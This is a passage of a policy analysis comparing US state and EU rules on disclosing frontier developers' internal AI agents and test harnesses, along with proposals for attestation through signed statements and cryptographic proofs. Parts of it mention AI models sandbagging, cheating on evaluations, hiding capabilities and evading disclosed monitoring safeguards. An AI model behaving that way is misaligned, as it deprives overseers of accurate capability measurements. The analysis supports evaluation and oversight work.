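SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), the summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies.

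The public doesn't see these summaries. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly shows that legislators removed risk assessments of internal models from the bill's public disclosures. Developers still have to publish a safety framework that includes their approach to risks from internal use. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report summarizing their risk assessments, and a system card can serve as that report. The law doesn't require developers to state a test's harness or budget in either document.

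Even the confidential summary may leave out the automation of AI research, the subject on which the harness matters most. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Automating AI research is not on this list, so a developer whose agents had doubled the pace of its research would have to discuss the speedup only if it thought the agents might also cause one of the listed harms.

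Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) notes that each report must state whether the incident involved internal use. An incident report could show that an internal agent is dangerous, but only after something has gone wrong.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million and added an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

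### New York's RAISE Act as enacted

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, an amendment that rewrote it, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), follows California's law closely. The wording differs a little, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York could use this wording to press developers for more about their test methods, although it is unclear how much detail would be enough.

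In New York, developers must send their summaries of internal-use risk to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to. The office can refuse a schedule it considers too slow, whereas in California the developer chooses the schedule. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the office must limit access to authorized staff. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

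The law treats a harness as separate from the model. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. To "deploy" a model includes making it available for "combination with other software", and a harness is such software. A developer that built a much better harness around the same model would not have a new frontier model and probably would not have to publish a new transparency report. An assessment of internal use should consider the tools that staff use with the model, but the summary sent to the state does not have to describe them.

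New York's office can ask for more. Section 1429 lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so it could adopt a rule requiring developers to describe their internal harnesses. Developers must also register every two years with a statement containing "all the information required by the office". A broad reading of that phrase would let the office ask about harnesses on the registration form. A developer could object that the law lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts for the statement, so a rule under section 1429 would be safer.

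The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to be covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

New York is still building its capacity to enforce the RAISE Act. Its new AI oversight office got its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The registration portal opened on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, 2026).

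### The EU's standard for elicitation

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice send a Model Report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, when they put a model with systemic risk on the market. Measure 7.1 of the Code requires the report to describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. A developer whose staff use the model to debug training runs should therefore report this, but could do it in one sentence without describing the harness.

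An appendix to the Code also requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in their tests and to minimize the risk of under-elicitation, for example by adapting the scaffolding, tools and computation or by fine-tuning the model. At a minimum, their elicitation has to match what relevant misusers could achieve and the context in which signatories expect people to use the model, with equivalent scaffolding and tools.

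These two provisions are more useful together. If a developer reports under Measure 7.1 that its staff will use the model for AI research, their research harness looks like part of the expected context. The AI Office would have good grounds to ask whether the safety tests used an equivalent harness. The developer might answer that "expected use" means use by customers, but this would be hard to reconcile with a Model Report that lists in-house development among the model's uses.

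The Code also treats a stronger harness as a possible reason to update the report. Kwon and Casper note that Measure 7.6 lists "access to additional tools" and an "increase in inference compute" as examples of relevant changes. The Code also generally calls for an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models on the market. It calls for public summaries only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

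The table compares the three regimes.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| What the developer reports about in-house use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | The model's use in developing, overseeing and evaluating models |
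| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Timing | Every three months, or a schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to | At market release, after material changes and usually every six months for top models |
| Public documents | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report | Summaries where necessary |
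| Standard for the test harness | None | None | State of the art, matched to misusers and expected use |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to demand more or to test | No specific power | Can add reporting duties; no power to test | Can demand information and test the model |

### What a regulator could do about a weak test

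Take the company whose model scored 31% on a test with a 50% threshold, but whose internal agent would have scored 67%. Suppose it tells regulators that the risk from internal use is low because the model is below the threshold, and an official suspects the test harness was weak.

In California, the official could ask the company for an explanation, but SB 53 doesn't require the company to hand over the harness or rerun the test. The state could sue over a misleading statement. The company would reply that the 31% score was accurate and that it honestly believed its conclusion. This defense would be strong if nobody at the company had run the internal agent on the test, but much weaker if staff had done so and withheld the 67% score.

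The state may have a better case under the company's own safety framework. Both state laws require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and allow penalties if it doesn't. If the framework OpenAI publishes under these laws still includes its promise to test with the best available scaffolds, knowingly testing with a much weaker harness could be a violation even if every number in the system card were correct. But a developer can avoid this risk by promising less, since neither law sets a minimum standard for elicitation.

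The state would still need evidence that a better harness existed. New York lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents but requires them to keep the full versions for five years. The law doesn't require the company to describe its harness, but if the company did so in a redacted passage, that description should still exist when the Attorney General sues.

Employees might supply the evidence instead. SB 53 protects staff who report concerns if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. These staff are some of the people most likely to know that a test used an inferior harness. New York dropped similar protections and third-party audits from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.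 A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that would also have required audits from 2030.

Officials could also compare developers' filings, and a summary that barely mentioned tools would stand out if other developers described theirs. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing confidential reports between states over a platform that financial regulators already use.

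The European Commission has much stronger powers. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand information it needs to check compliance, which could include a description of the internal harness and any scores from it. If the answer is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The company might dispute whether access to "the model" extends to a private harness, but refusing or giving a misleading answer can lead to a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

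### Testing the gaps against the texts

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules on internal deployment: unclear scope, assessments that go out of date as systems change, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them. They wrote in January 2026, before New York's amendment became law. Most of their analysis still holds, but some gaps are narrower or wider than they suggest.

Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use, an omission they criticize, but in New York's text the word appears only in the duty to explain how the developer reviews its assessments before using a model extensively in-house. The duty to send summaries covers any amount of internal use. A more serious problem is that developers have to summarize "any assessment", so a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to send. A developer has to explain in its framework how it assesses internal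 risks, and it has to follow that framework, but neither state specifies how often or how thoroughly it must test.

New York's law is also limited to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A developer that trained an unreleased model in California and let only its staff there use it could probably leave that model out of its New York filings, though it would still have to send California a summary.

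The scope of the EU's rules is harder to settle. Kwon and Casper argue that most operational in-house models are covered, because Recital 97 of the AI Act treats a model as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. They also argue that regulators will mainly receive high-level frameworks for internal-only systems, since Model Reports are due only when a model goes on the market. These positions are difficult to reconcile, because if an in-house model counts as being on the market, its developer should have to submit a Model Report.

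The same recital has an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that only tidies internal documentation would probably qualify. An agent that helps train the company's next commercial model probably would not, but a developer could argue that its customers are buying the finished model and not the research behind it. Until the Commission or a court decides the question, developers could withhold reports on some of their strongest agents.

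The gap in timing is wider than Kwon and Casper suggest. They describe the state summaries as quarterly, but both laws allow other schedules. Even three months can be too long. OpenAI researchers' use of AI grew so fast in autumn 2026 that a summary written in August could have been badly out of date before the next one was due. The EU's triggers for extra tools and computation are better suited to such changes, but the developer decides whether a change is material, so it could add ten tools one at a time and judge each too minor to report.

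Kwon and Casper are right that regulators depend on the companies. California and New York receive summaries instead of the underlying test data, and neither state's law provides for inspections. New York's registration requirement identifies the developers but not the agents they run. The paper doesn't discuss New York's section 1429, which could narrow this gap without a new statute. California's SB 53 has no equivalent. However, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to definitions, including "frontier model", every year starting by January 1, 2027, under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

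### Federal law and the White House accord

No federal statute requires similar reports. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. "Code" could well include the harness. But the bill's main sanction for not complying is a ban on deploying the model, and the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. According to Kwon and Casper, the department therefore could not use the ban to enforce compliance for a system kept inside the company.

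Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation in late September 2026 and that President Trump opposed a federal law. Congress had also tried and failed to preempt state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump had signed an executive order against state laws he considered obstructive, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and New York later amended the RAISE Act and opened registration.

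On September 29, 2026, the White House announced a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, in place of legislation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it and agreed to adopt internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, and to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work. At each company, a board committee will evaluate the reports from internal and external auditors.

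An auditor could reasonably ask whether a company tests its models in harnesses as strong as those its staff use, because weak tests would make capability monitoring a poor control. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A law that only made those steps compulsory would require the audits but still not give regulators the results.

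## Proposals for disclosing internal tooling

Researchers have asked developers to disclose more about their in-house AI than the law requires. The most detailed proposals cover the models, the work they do and how people oversee them, but not how the harness in a published safety test compares with the one that staff use.

### What researchers have asked for

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions for developers to answer about the models they use in-house, in four categories.

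| Category | What developers would disclose | What it could reveal about the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How in-house models relate to public ones and differ from them in ability; scores on a few benchmarks; the share of computing that goes to in-house models | Its strength, if the developer says which harness produced the scores |
| Usage | The kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; how much of the training pipeline's changes a human expert reviews | Whether it can keep an agent going for hours or days |
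| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; how the developer stress-tested them; scores on tests for misalignment | Its monitoring and approval rules |
| Governance | Banned uses; rules for staff; responses to worrying behavior; how often the developer reviews its practices; who has access | Some limits on its permissions |

None of the 15 questions is about the harness. The closest is a request for scores on benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro. A developer could answer it truthfully with the result from a standard harness even if its staff used a stronger one. Charnock and colleagues note that such benchmarks require careful choices of method, but they don't ask developers to report those choices.

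They would prioritize four questions that they think offer a large benefit with little downside. One is how the capabilities of in-house models differ from those of public ones. For checking the strength of dangerous-capability tests, it would be much more useful to require developers to compare the agents their staff use with those customers can use.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They prefer a separate report to a section in the system card, because a system card is tied to a model's release and could miss in-house work unconnected to that model. This schedule would suit harnesses, since a developer can improve one without releasing anything.

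*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects human oversight. Some would reveal a little about in-house agents. A list of the actions that AI systems may take with and without human approval would describe the harness's permission rules. Figures on how a company divides its computing among research activities would give a rough idea of its agents' computing budgets. But Chan and colleagues treat the harness mainly as a complication. When discussing test scores, they count trying out different scaffolds as a cost and warn that differences between scaffolds make scores hard to compare. They don't ask companies to say which scaffold they used for each score.

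METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* asked developers to publish their policies for deciding when to scale up, disclosing dangerous capabilities and reducing the risks of in-house use. Its June 2025 post *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* gives METR's views on the information outsiders need to see those risks. A newer METR proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, covers a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. An estimate of the speedup would reflect the in-house harness, because staff work with it every day, but it would not show how the same agent would score on a published hacking test.

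OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations comes closest to covering the harness. It recommends that a report on an agent include:

- the claim that the test is meant to support;
- the content of the tasks;
- the tested system, including the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards;
- the budget, in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money;
- the elicitation methods, and how closely the test reflects the broader claim;
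- the checks for problems such as cheating, refusals and sandbagging.

Where it applies, the budget should include the expected cost of a success, which can make a low score look more worrying. If an attempt costs $60 and succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average, or $1,200, for one success. Checks for cheating can matter just as much. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when it stopped counting successes that came from cheating. OpenAI also wants evaluators to call a result a lower bound if performance is still improving after they have pushed elicitation as far as they can.

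A reader with such a report could nearly rebuild the test, unless the evaluator left out details for security or confidentiality, which OpenAI allows. But the reader would learn about only one of the two agents. OpenAI also wrote the list for outside evaluators. Developers who applied it to themselves would have to explain how closely each test reflects the broader claim. For a claim about automating their own research, they could hardly do this without discussing their in-house agents.

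### What would answer the harness question

A developer could explain in about a page how the harness in its published test compares with the strongest agent its staff use. The page would describe the test harness, list the main differences between the two, and give both agents' scores on the same tasks, with budgets and dates.

The list of differences should come with the scores, because Fan and colleagues found that extra tools don't always help. Both scores have to come from the tasks behind the safety claim, since a harness that is better for fixing software may be worse for biology. If the developer has several in-house agents, it should report the one that does best on those tasks or, if it hasn't compared them, the one that staff use most for similar work.

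If the developer also reports a third run with the test harness and the in-house budget, the budgets show how much of the gap an outsider could close by spending more money.

Dates matter because staff may use a model long before the public hears of it. According to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement. The developer also has to decide which date counts as the start of in-house use. A METR chart of Anthropic's internal models, reproduced in Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026), uses the date when most employees could use the model. The same rule would work for a harness, so a prototype that only two engineers had tried would not count as the in-house agent.

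The record below is an illustration. The company, the model and all the figures are fictional.

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model X is below our 50% threshold for debugging AI research code |
| Tasks | 100 bugs from our past experiments, with the same scoring in every run |
| Test harness | Our public coding agent, with a command line, file editing and compaction |
| Strongest in-house agent | The same model and tools, plus a search of past experiment logs and up to 16 subagents |
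| Budget per task | Test: 5 million tokens, one attempt, $6. In-house: 40 million tokens, one attempt, $48 |
| Score in the published test | 31% |
| Score with the test harness and in-house budget | 39% |
| Score of the in-house agent | 44% |
| Cheating and refusals | Two cheating attempts, both scored as failures; no refusals |
| Dates | Most staff had the in-house agent from July 20; all runs took place on August 3–7 |
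| Changes since then | New tool for reading training logs added on September 14; not retested |

Someone who saw only the published score would think the model was 19 points below the threshold, but the in-house agent is only 6 points below it. That gap is barely more than the standard error of about 5 points, so the company can't be confident that its claim is true. It would have to test more tasks or rely on safeguards.

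The budget accounts for 8 points of the 13-point gap, and the harness accounts for the other 5. An outside evaluator could recover the 8 points by spending $48 per task instead of $6. According to the last row, the gap may have grown since August, and a regulator could ask for a new run.

A fictional record can leave out some practical difficulties. An in-house tool may have nothing to work on in a test, as when a tool for searching experiment logs is included in a hacking exercise. The developer should then say which tools were inactive, or readers might take a small gap as evidence that the tools don't help with real work. Readers also have to trust the entries unless a signed statement or technical proof backs them. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because others could later use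 a written record to hold them to account.

### What disclosure would cost

Developers may object that their tools are trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues discuss a similar worry about computing budgets and unreleased models, and suggest that developers publish general summaries or release details after a delay. These options suit harnesses better than most other secrets, because someone judging a test needs the scores more than the design. The illustrative record shows that the company has a search tool for experiment logs but not how it works. A rival would learn something from this and from the 5-point gain, but many rivals have probably thought of such a tool already. A developer with a novel harness could publish the scores and describe the design only to a regulator or evaluator.

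Disclosure could also help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) warns that reports on biological tests can make people more aware of how to misuse AI. A description of a strong hacking harness would be more directly useful to an attacker. Even the scores could do some harm. If a developer announced that a better harness raised its model's hacking score from 31% to 67%, attackers would know that such a harness was worth building.

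This is a good reason to keep the details of hacking and biology harnesses confidential, but a much weaker reason for secrecy about automated AI research, where the harness gap matters most. A tool that searches a company's experiment logs is no use for attacking anyone else. The main exception is monitoring, where Charnock and colleagues point out that details of safeguards could help a misaligned model evade them, so developers should leave those details out of a public record.

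Disclosing a large harness gap might also push rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about companies that move more of their computing to in-house research, and suggest confidential reports when even a summary would reveal too much. But OpenAI already publishes its agents' success rates and its researchers' spending on AI, so publishing its harness gap would probably add little to the pressure on rivals.

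Brinton argues that secrecy intensifies the AI race. He estimates that Anthropic's in-house models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capabilities index between late February and late September 2026. He would restrict developers to publicly released models for in-house research. Outsiders could then test the same models that staff use, but not necessarily in the same harness, because developers could still keep theirs private.

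The computing cost of a comparison is modest. In the illustrative record, the two extra runs would cost at most $9,600, about the same as four days of AI use by the median OpenAI researcher in October 2026. Staff time might cost more, because engineers would have to adapt an agent built for the company's own systems to a sealed test environment. Charnock and colleagues don't estimate staff costs, but they expect setting up the process to be most of the work on their proposed reports. Developers could save effort by making the comparison only for tests that support a safety claim. They could also repeat it only after a major change, and otherwise confirm that the last result still applies.

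Developers' incentive to avoid examining their own agents is harder to deal with. Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, warn that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. For example, a developer could avoid having to report an embarrassing gap by never running its in-house agent on a hacking test. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping reviews confidential, which would reduce the damage to a developer's reputation, but a developer might still prefer not to give a regulator evidence that its model is over a threshold.

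A better solution is to require an entry whether or not the developer ran the comparison. A developer that had not run it would have to write "not run" and explain why, and regulators could count the missing score against the claim. Some developers would still skip the comparison to avoid reporting a bad score, but readers would know they had skipped it. This would fit the format proposed in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, in which a company compiles the evidence about its risks and discusses the biggest problems with its own practices. A company trying to prove its model safe has more reason not to mention a missing test.

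### Public summaries and confidential files

Most of these replies rely on tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary while regulators or evaluators get a fuller file. Sixteen companies have already accepted this principle in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Belfield (2025) quotes in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*. They promised to be publicly transparent about their safety practices, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They also agreed to share more detail with trusted actors, including their home governments.

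Proposals differ in who would see which information. For biological tests, the Frontier Model Forum separates information for the public, information for trusted experts and information a company keeps to itself. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive metrics confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, has a more demanding plan for the United States. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), it proposes that the largest developers send the government confidential quarterly reports on the automation of their AI research, and report material changes within four business days. The government would publish an annual report combining the companies' figures. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported in October on an ARI framework with a similar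 aim. ARI's list of topics does not mention harnesses, but it wants the reports to center on metrics the government can audit, and a harness gap would be such a metric.

A developer could publish all of the illustrative record except the details of its tools. Regulators and evaluators could also receive the prompts, full descriptions of the tools and logs of the runs. The public would still see the two scores, the most important part of the record. If the scores were also confidential, as they might be for a hacking test, the public would have to rely on someone else's judgement that the gap between them was small enough.

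Combined figures would hide even more information. Suppose three companies each score 31% on a test with a threshold of 50%, and their harness gaps are 2, 4 and 36 points. A public report would give an average gap of 14 points, which suggests that all three claims hold. But the third company's agent would score 67%, over the threshold, and nobody outside the government could tell which company it was.

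Showing the comparisons only to a few officials would also prevent outside researchers from finding mistakes, such as tasks that were too easy or a budget too small to show the in-house agent's advantage. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could check. Methods for measuring harness gaps are at least as immature.

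A plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the opposite extreme from confidential filing. Under the plan, which Cotra (2026) describes in *Total research transparency would be nice*, anyone could see almost anything an AI researcher can see, and could run any experiment a researcher can run. Outsiders could then measure the harness gap themselves. But the plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China to regulate AI jointly, and developers would have to give up most of their trade secrets.

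Under a tiered system, reviewers can reduce what the public loses by reporting how much the withheld material matters. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, as well as the redactions in the public version. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

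This works only if the reviewer considers everything the developer left out. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not assess whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A developer could omit its in-house agent's score in the same way, without any visible redaction.

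## Attestation by signed statement and by technical proof

A developer could put a false score in a disclosure record, and most readers couldn't tell. An attestation is a statement about what a developer built, used or ran, backed either by the signature of someone who would suffer if it were false or by a technical proof that a particular program produced a particular result. A signed statement can cover anything a company knows about itself, while a technical proof covers much less but doesn't depend on the company's honesty.

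### METR's assurance checklist

An evaluator with access only to the model can't easily tell whether the developer has trained it to hide what it can do, or knows a much better way to use it. METR therefore gave OpenAI a list of questions, which METR called an "assurance checklist", for its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's capabilities and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading.

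The public could not read the full exchange. Sato, who works at METR, said in an online comment that METR had redacted further details of the checklist and its specific language. METR also removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. Sato added that no redaction affected METR's conclusions or tone. But the exact wording of an assurance determines what it rules out, so readers had to trust that METR had made the wording precise enough.

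METR used the checklist again in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It sent OpenAI the questions on November 5 and received answers to the most critical ones on November 10. This time, METR published a summary that lists each assumption behind its risk assessment next to what OpenAI had asserted. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. It also said it had shared with METR any elicitation techniques or internal tools "known to drastically improve performance".

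That last assurance is directly relevant to the harness gap, but OpenAI could have given it honestly and still had a stronger in-house agent. If nobody at the company had compared an internal tool with METR's harness, the tool was not "known" to help. An agent that raised a score from 31% to 44%, like the one in the fictional disclosure record, might not count as a drastic improvement. A larger budget is arguably neither a tool nor an elicitation technique. The summary also doesn't specify whether "shared" means that METR could use the tools or only that OpenAI had told METR about them. OpenAI's full answers may have been more precise, since METR received more detail than it published.

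METR ran two checks of its own. It allowed the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried the public Codex harness, which gave an estimated time horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual harness, though the two sets of tasks were not identical. These checks make it unlikely that a larger token budget or the public Codex harness would have changed METR's conclusions. For private tools, METR had only OpenAI's assurance, and it stated that it had assumed OpenAI's answers were true without independently verifying them.

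In 2026, METR began to ask such questions about companies as well as individual models, starting with its pilot Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the four participating companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a secondary summary, lists capabilities, internal AI use and monitoring as the topics of the written questionnaire. It also describes a later stage in which the companies could redact claims before publication.

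METR could reuse the answers to its pilot questionnaire. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it updated answers to "key claims" from that questionnaire, and Anthropic later answered a questionnaire about Mythos 5.1. If a company changes its answer about internal tools between February and June, an evaluator can ask what changed and whether an earlier test result still holds.

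### What gives a signed statement force

METR's published summary attributes the November assurances to OpenAI without naming anyone who signed them, and it mentions no penalty for a false answer. OpenAI had reasons to be truthful, including its reputation and its working relationship with METR, but its assurances were not attestations in the sense used here.

Having a named person sign the statement gives that person a reason to find out whether it is true. An employee who deals with outside evaluators could honestly write that they know of no stronger agent because they had not asked. A head of research who had to sign for the whole company would have a strong reason to ask every team that builds agents. The statement should therefore describe how the signatory searched as well as what they found, so that they can't rely on ignorance.

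Liability deters false statements only to the extent that someone might discover them. If the chance of discovery is q and the loss on discovery is L, the expected loss from lying is q × L. California's law sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. If a false statement covered by that law has a one in ten chance of being discovered, the expected fine is at most $100,000. That is trivial for any company the law covers, so most of the deterrence has to come from the risk to the signatory's career and the company's reputation.

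The statement also has to be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. A company could argue for months about whether a tool improved performance "drastically". It would have much less room to argue about a statement such as this one:

> On August 7, no agent available to more than 50 of our staff scored above 44% on these 100 tasks with any budget up to 40 million tokens per task. We ran every agent on the attached list.

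An inspector could disprove the signed statement by finding an agent missing from the list, or by running one that scored 60%. Signing it honestly would also be expensive, because the company would have to run the test in every agent on the list.

### Running a test in protected hardware

A technical proof usually starts with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that matches it. A developer can therefore publish a harness's fingerprint while keeping the harness secret. If the developer later shows an inspector a different program, the fingerprints won't match.

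A fingerprint alone doesn't show that the developer ran the program. For that, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the computer's operator cannot read it or interfere with it. Their design covers a model, the test code and the test data. A version for agents would also have to cover the harness and the budget, and could work as follows:

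1. The evaluator chooses the tasks and the scoring code, and agrees them with a regulator if there is one.
2. The developer publishes fingerprints of the model, the harness (including its prompts and tools) and the budget settings.
3. The protected machine starts up from publicly known software. Its chip measures that software and signs the measurement with a key that nobody can extract. The developer and the evaluator both check the signature.
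4. The developer sends the model and harness in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with the tasks. Neither can read the other's files.
5. The machine decrypts the files, checks them against the fingerprints, runs the agent on the tasks and calculates a score.
6. The chip signs a record that ties the score to all the fingerprints, and the record goes into a public log.

Anyone could then confirm that a specific model, harness and budget produced the reported score, without the developer having to reveal its harness or the evaluator having to reveal its tasks.

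Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarizing and responses to toxic messages. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of running the model on a graphics processor (GPU). But their price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the protected version and $0.12 for the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The figure of 21.7 matches their unprotected run on an ordinary processor, which cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens.

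The prototype was also slow. At 1.84 tokens per second, an agent would need about a month to generate 5 million tokens. Most of the extra cost and time came from using ordinary processors, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with the same kind of protection could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. When they wrote, this protection did not extend across several GPUs, which limited the size of the model.

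Protected hardware can cause under-elicitation. To fit the available memory, Schnabl and colleagues used a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, which also had a larger context window. A developer claiming that its model lacks a dangerous capability might welcome the lower score. The signed record would be accurate, but it would describe a weaker system than the one staff use.

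The evaluator also has to trust the company that makes the hardware. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its protected H100 chips defend against. That exclusion matters more here than in ordinary cloud computing, because the developer may have the machines in its own building. If the same test ran on hardware from several makers, a forger would have to defeat all of them. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the model or the tasks.

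Agents create two further problems. A harness can call a service on another machine, and the harness's fingerprint covers the code that makes the call but not what the service does. The test would have to run such services inside the protected environment or record their responses. A developer could also run the test 20 times and release only the lowest score. The evaluator should register each run before it starts, so that a missing result is visible.

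### Cryptographic proof of a model's output

A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that lets anyone check that a computation was done correctly without seeing the secret inputs or having to trust a chip maker. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied such proofs to evaluations. The developer runs a model with fixed, private weights on a dataset, produces proofs for the outputs, and packages them as an attestation that the model achieved the stated score.

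The obstacle has been the time needed to produce a proof. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that this has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, but that researchers have been closing the gap over the past two years. For example, *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that covers every token a model generates in response to a prompt.

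In November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve with academic and industry collaborators. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains, a provider first commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that this could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

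*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports FlashProve's computing time and proof size. Committing to the model takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 chip can then prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to verify. Overall, proving used 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

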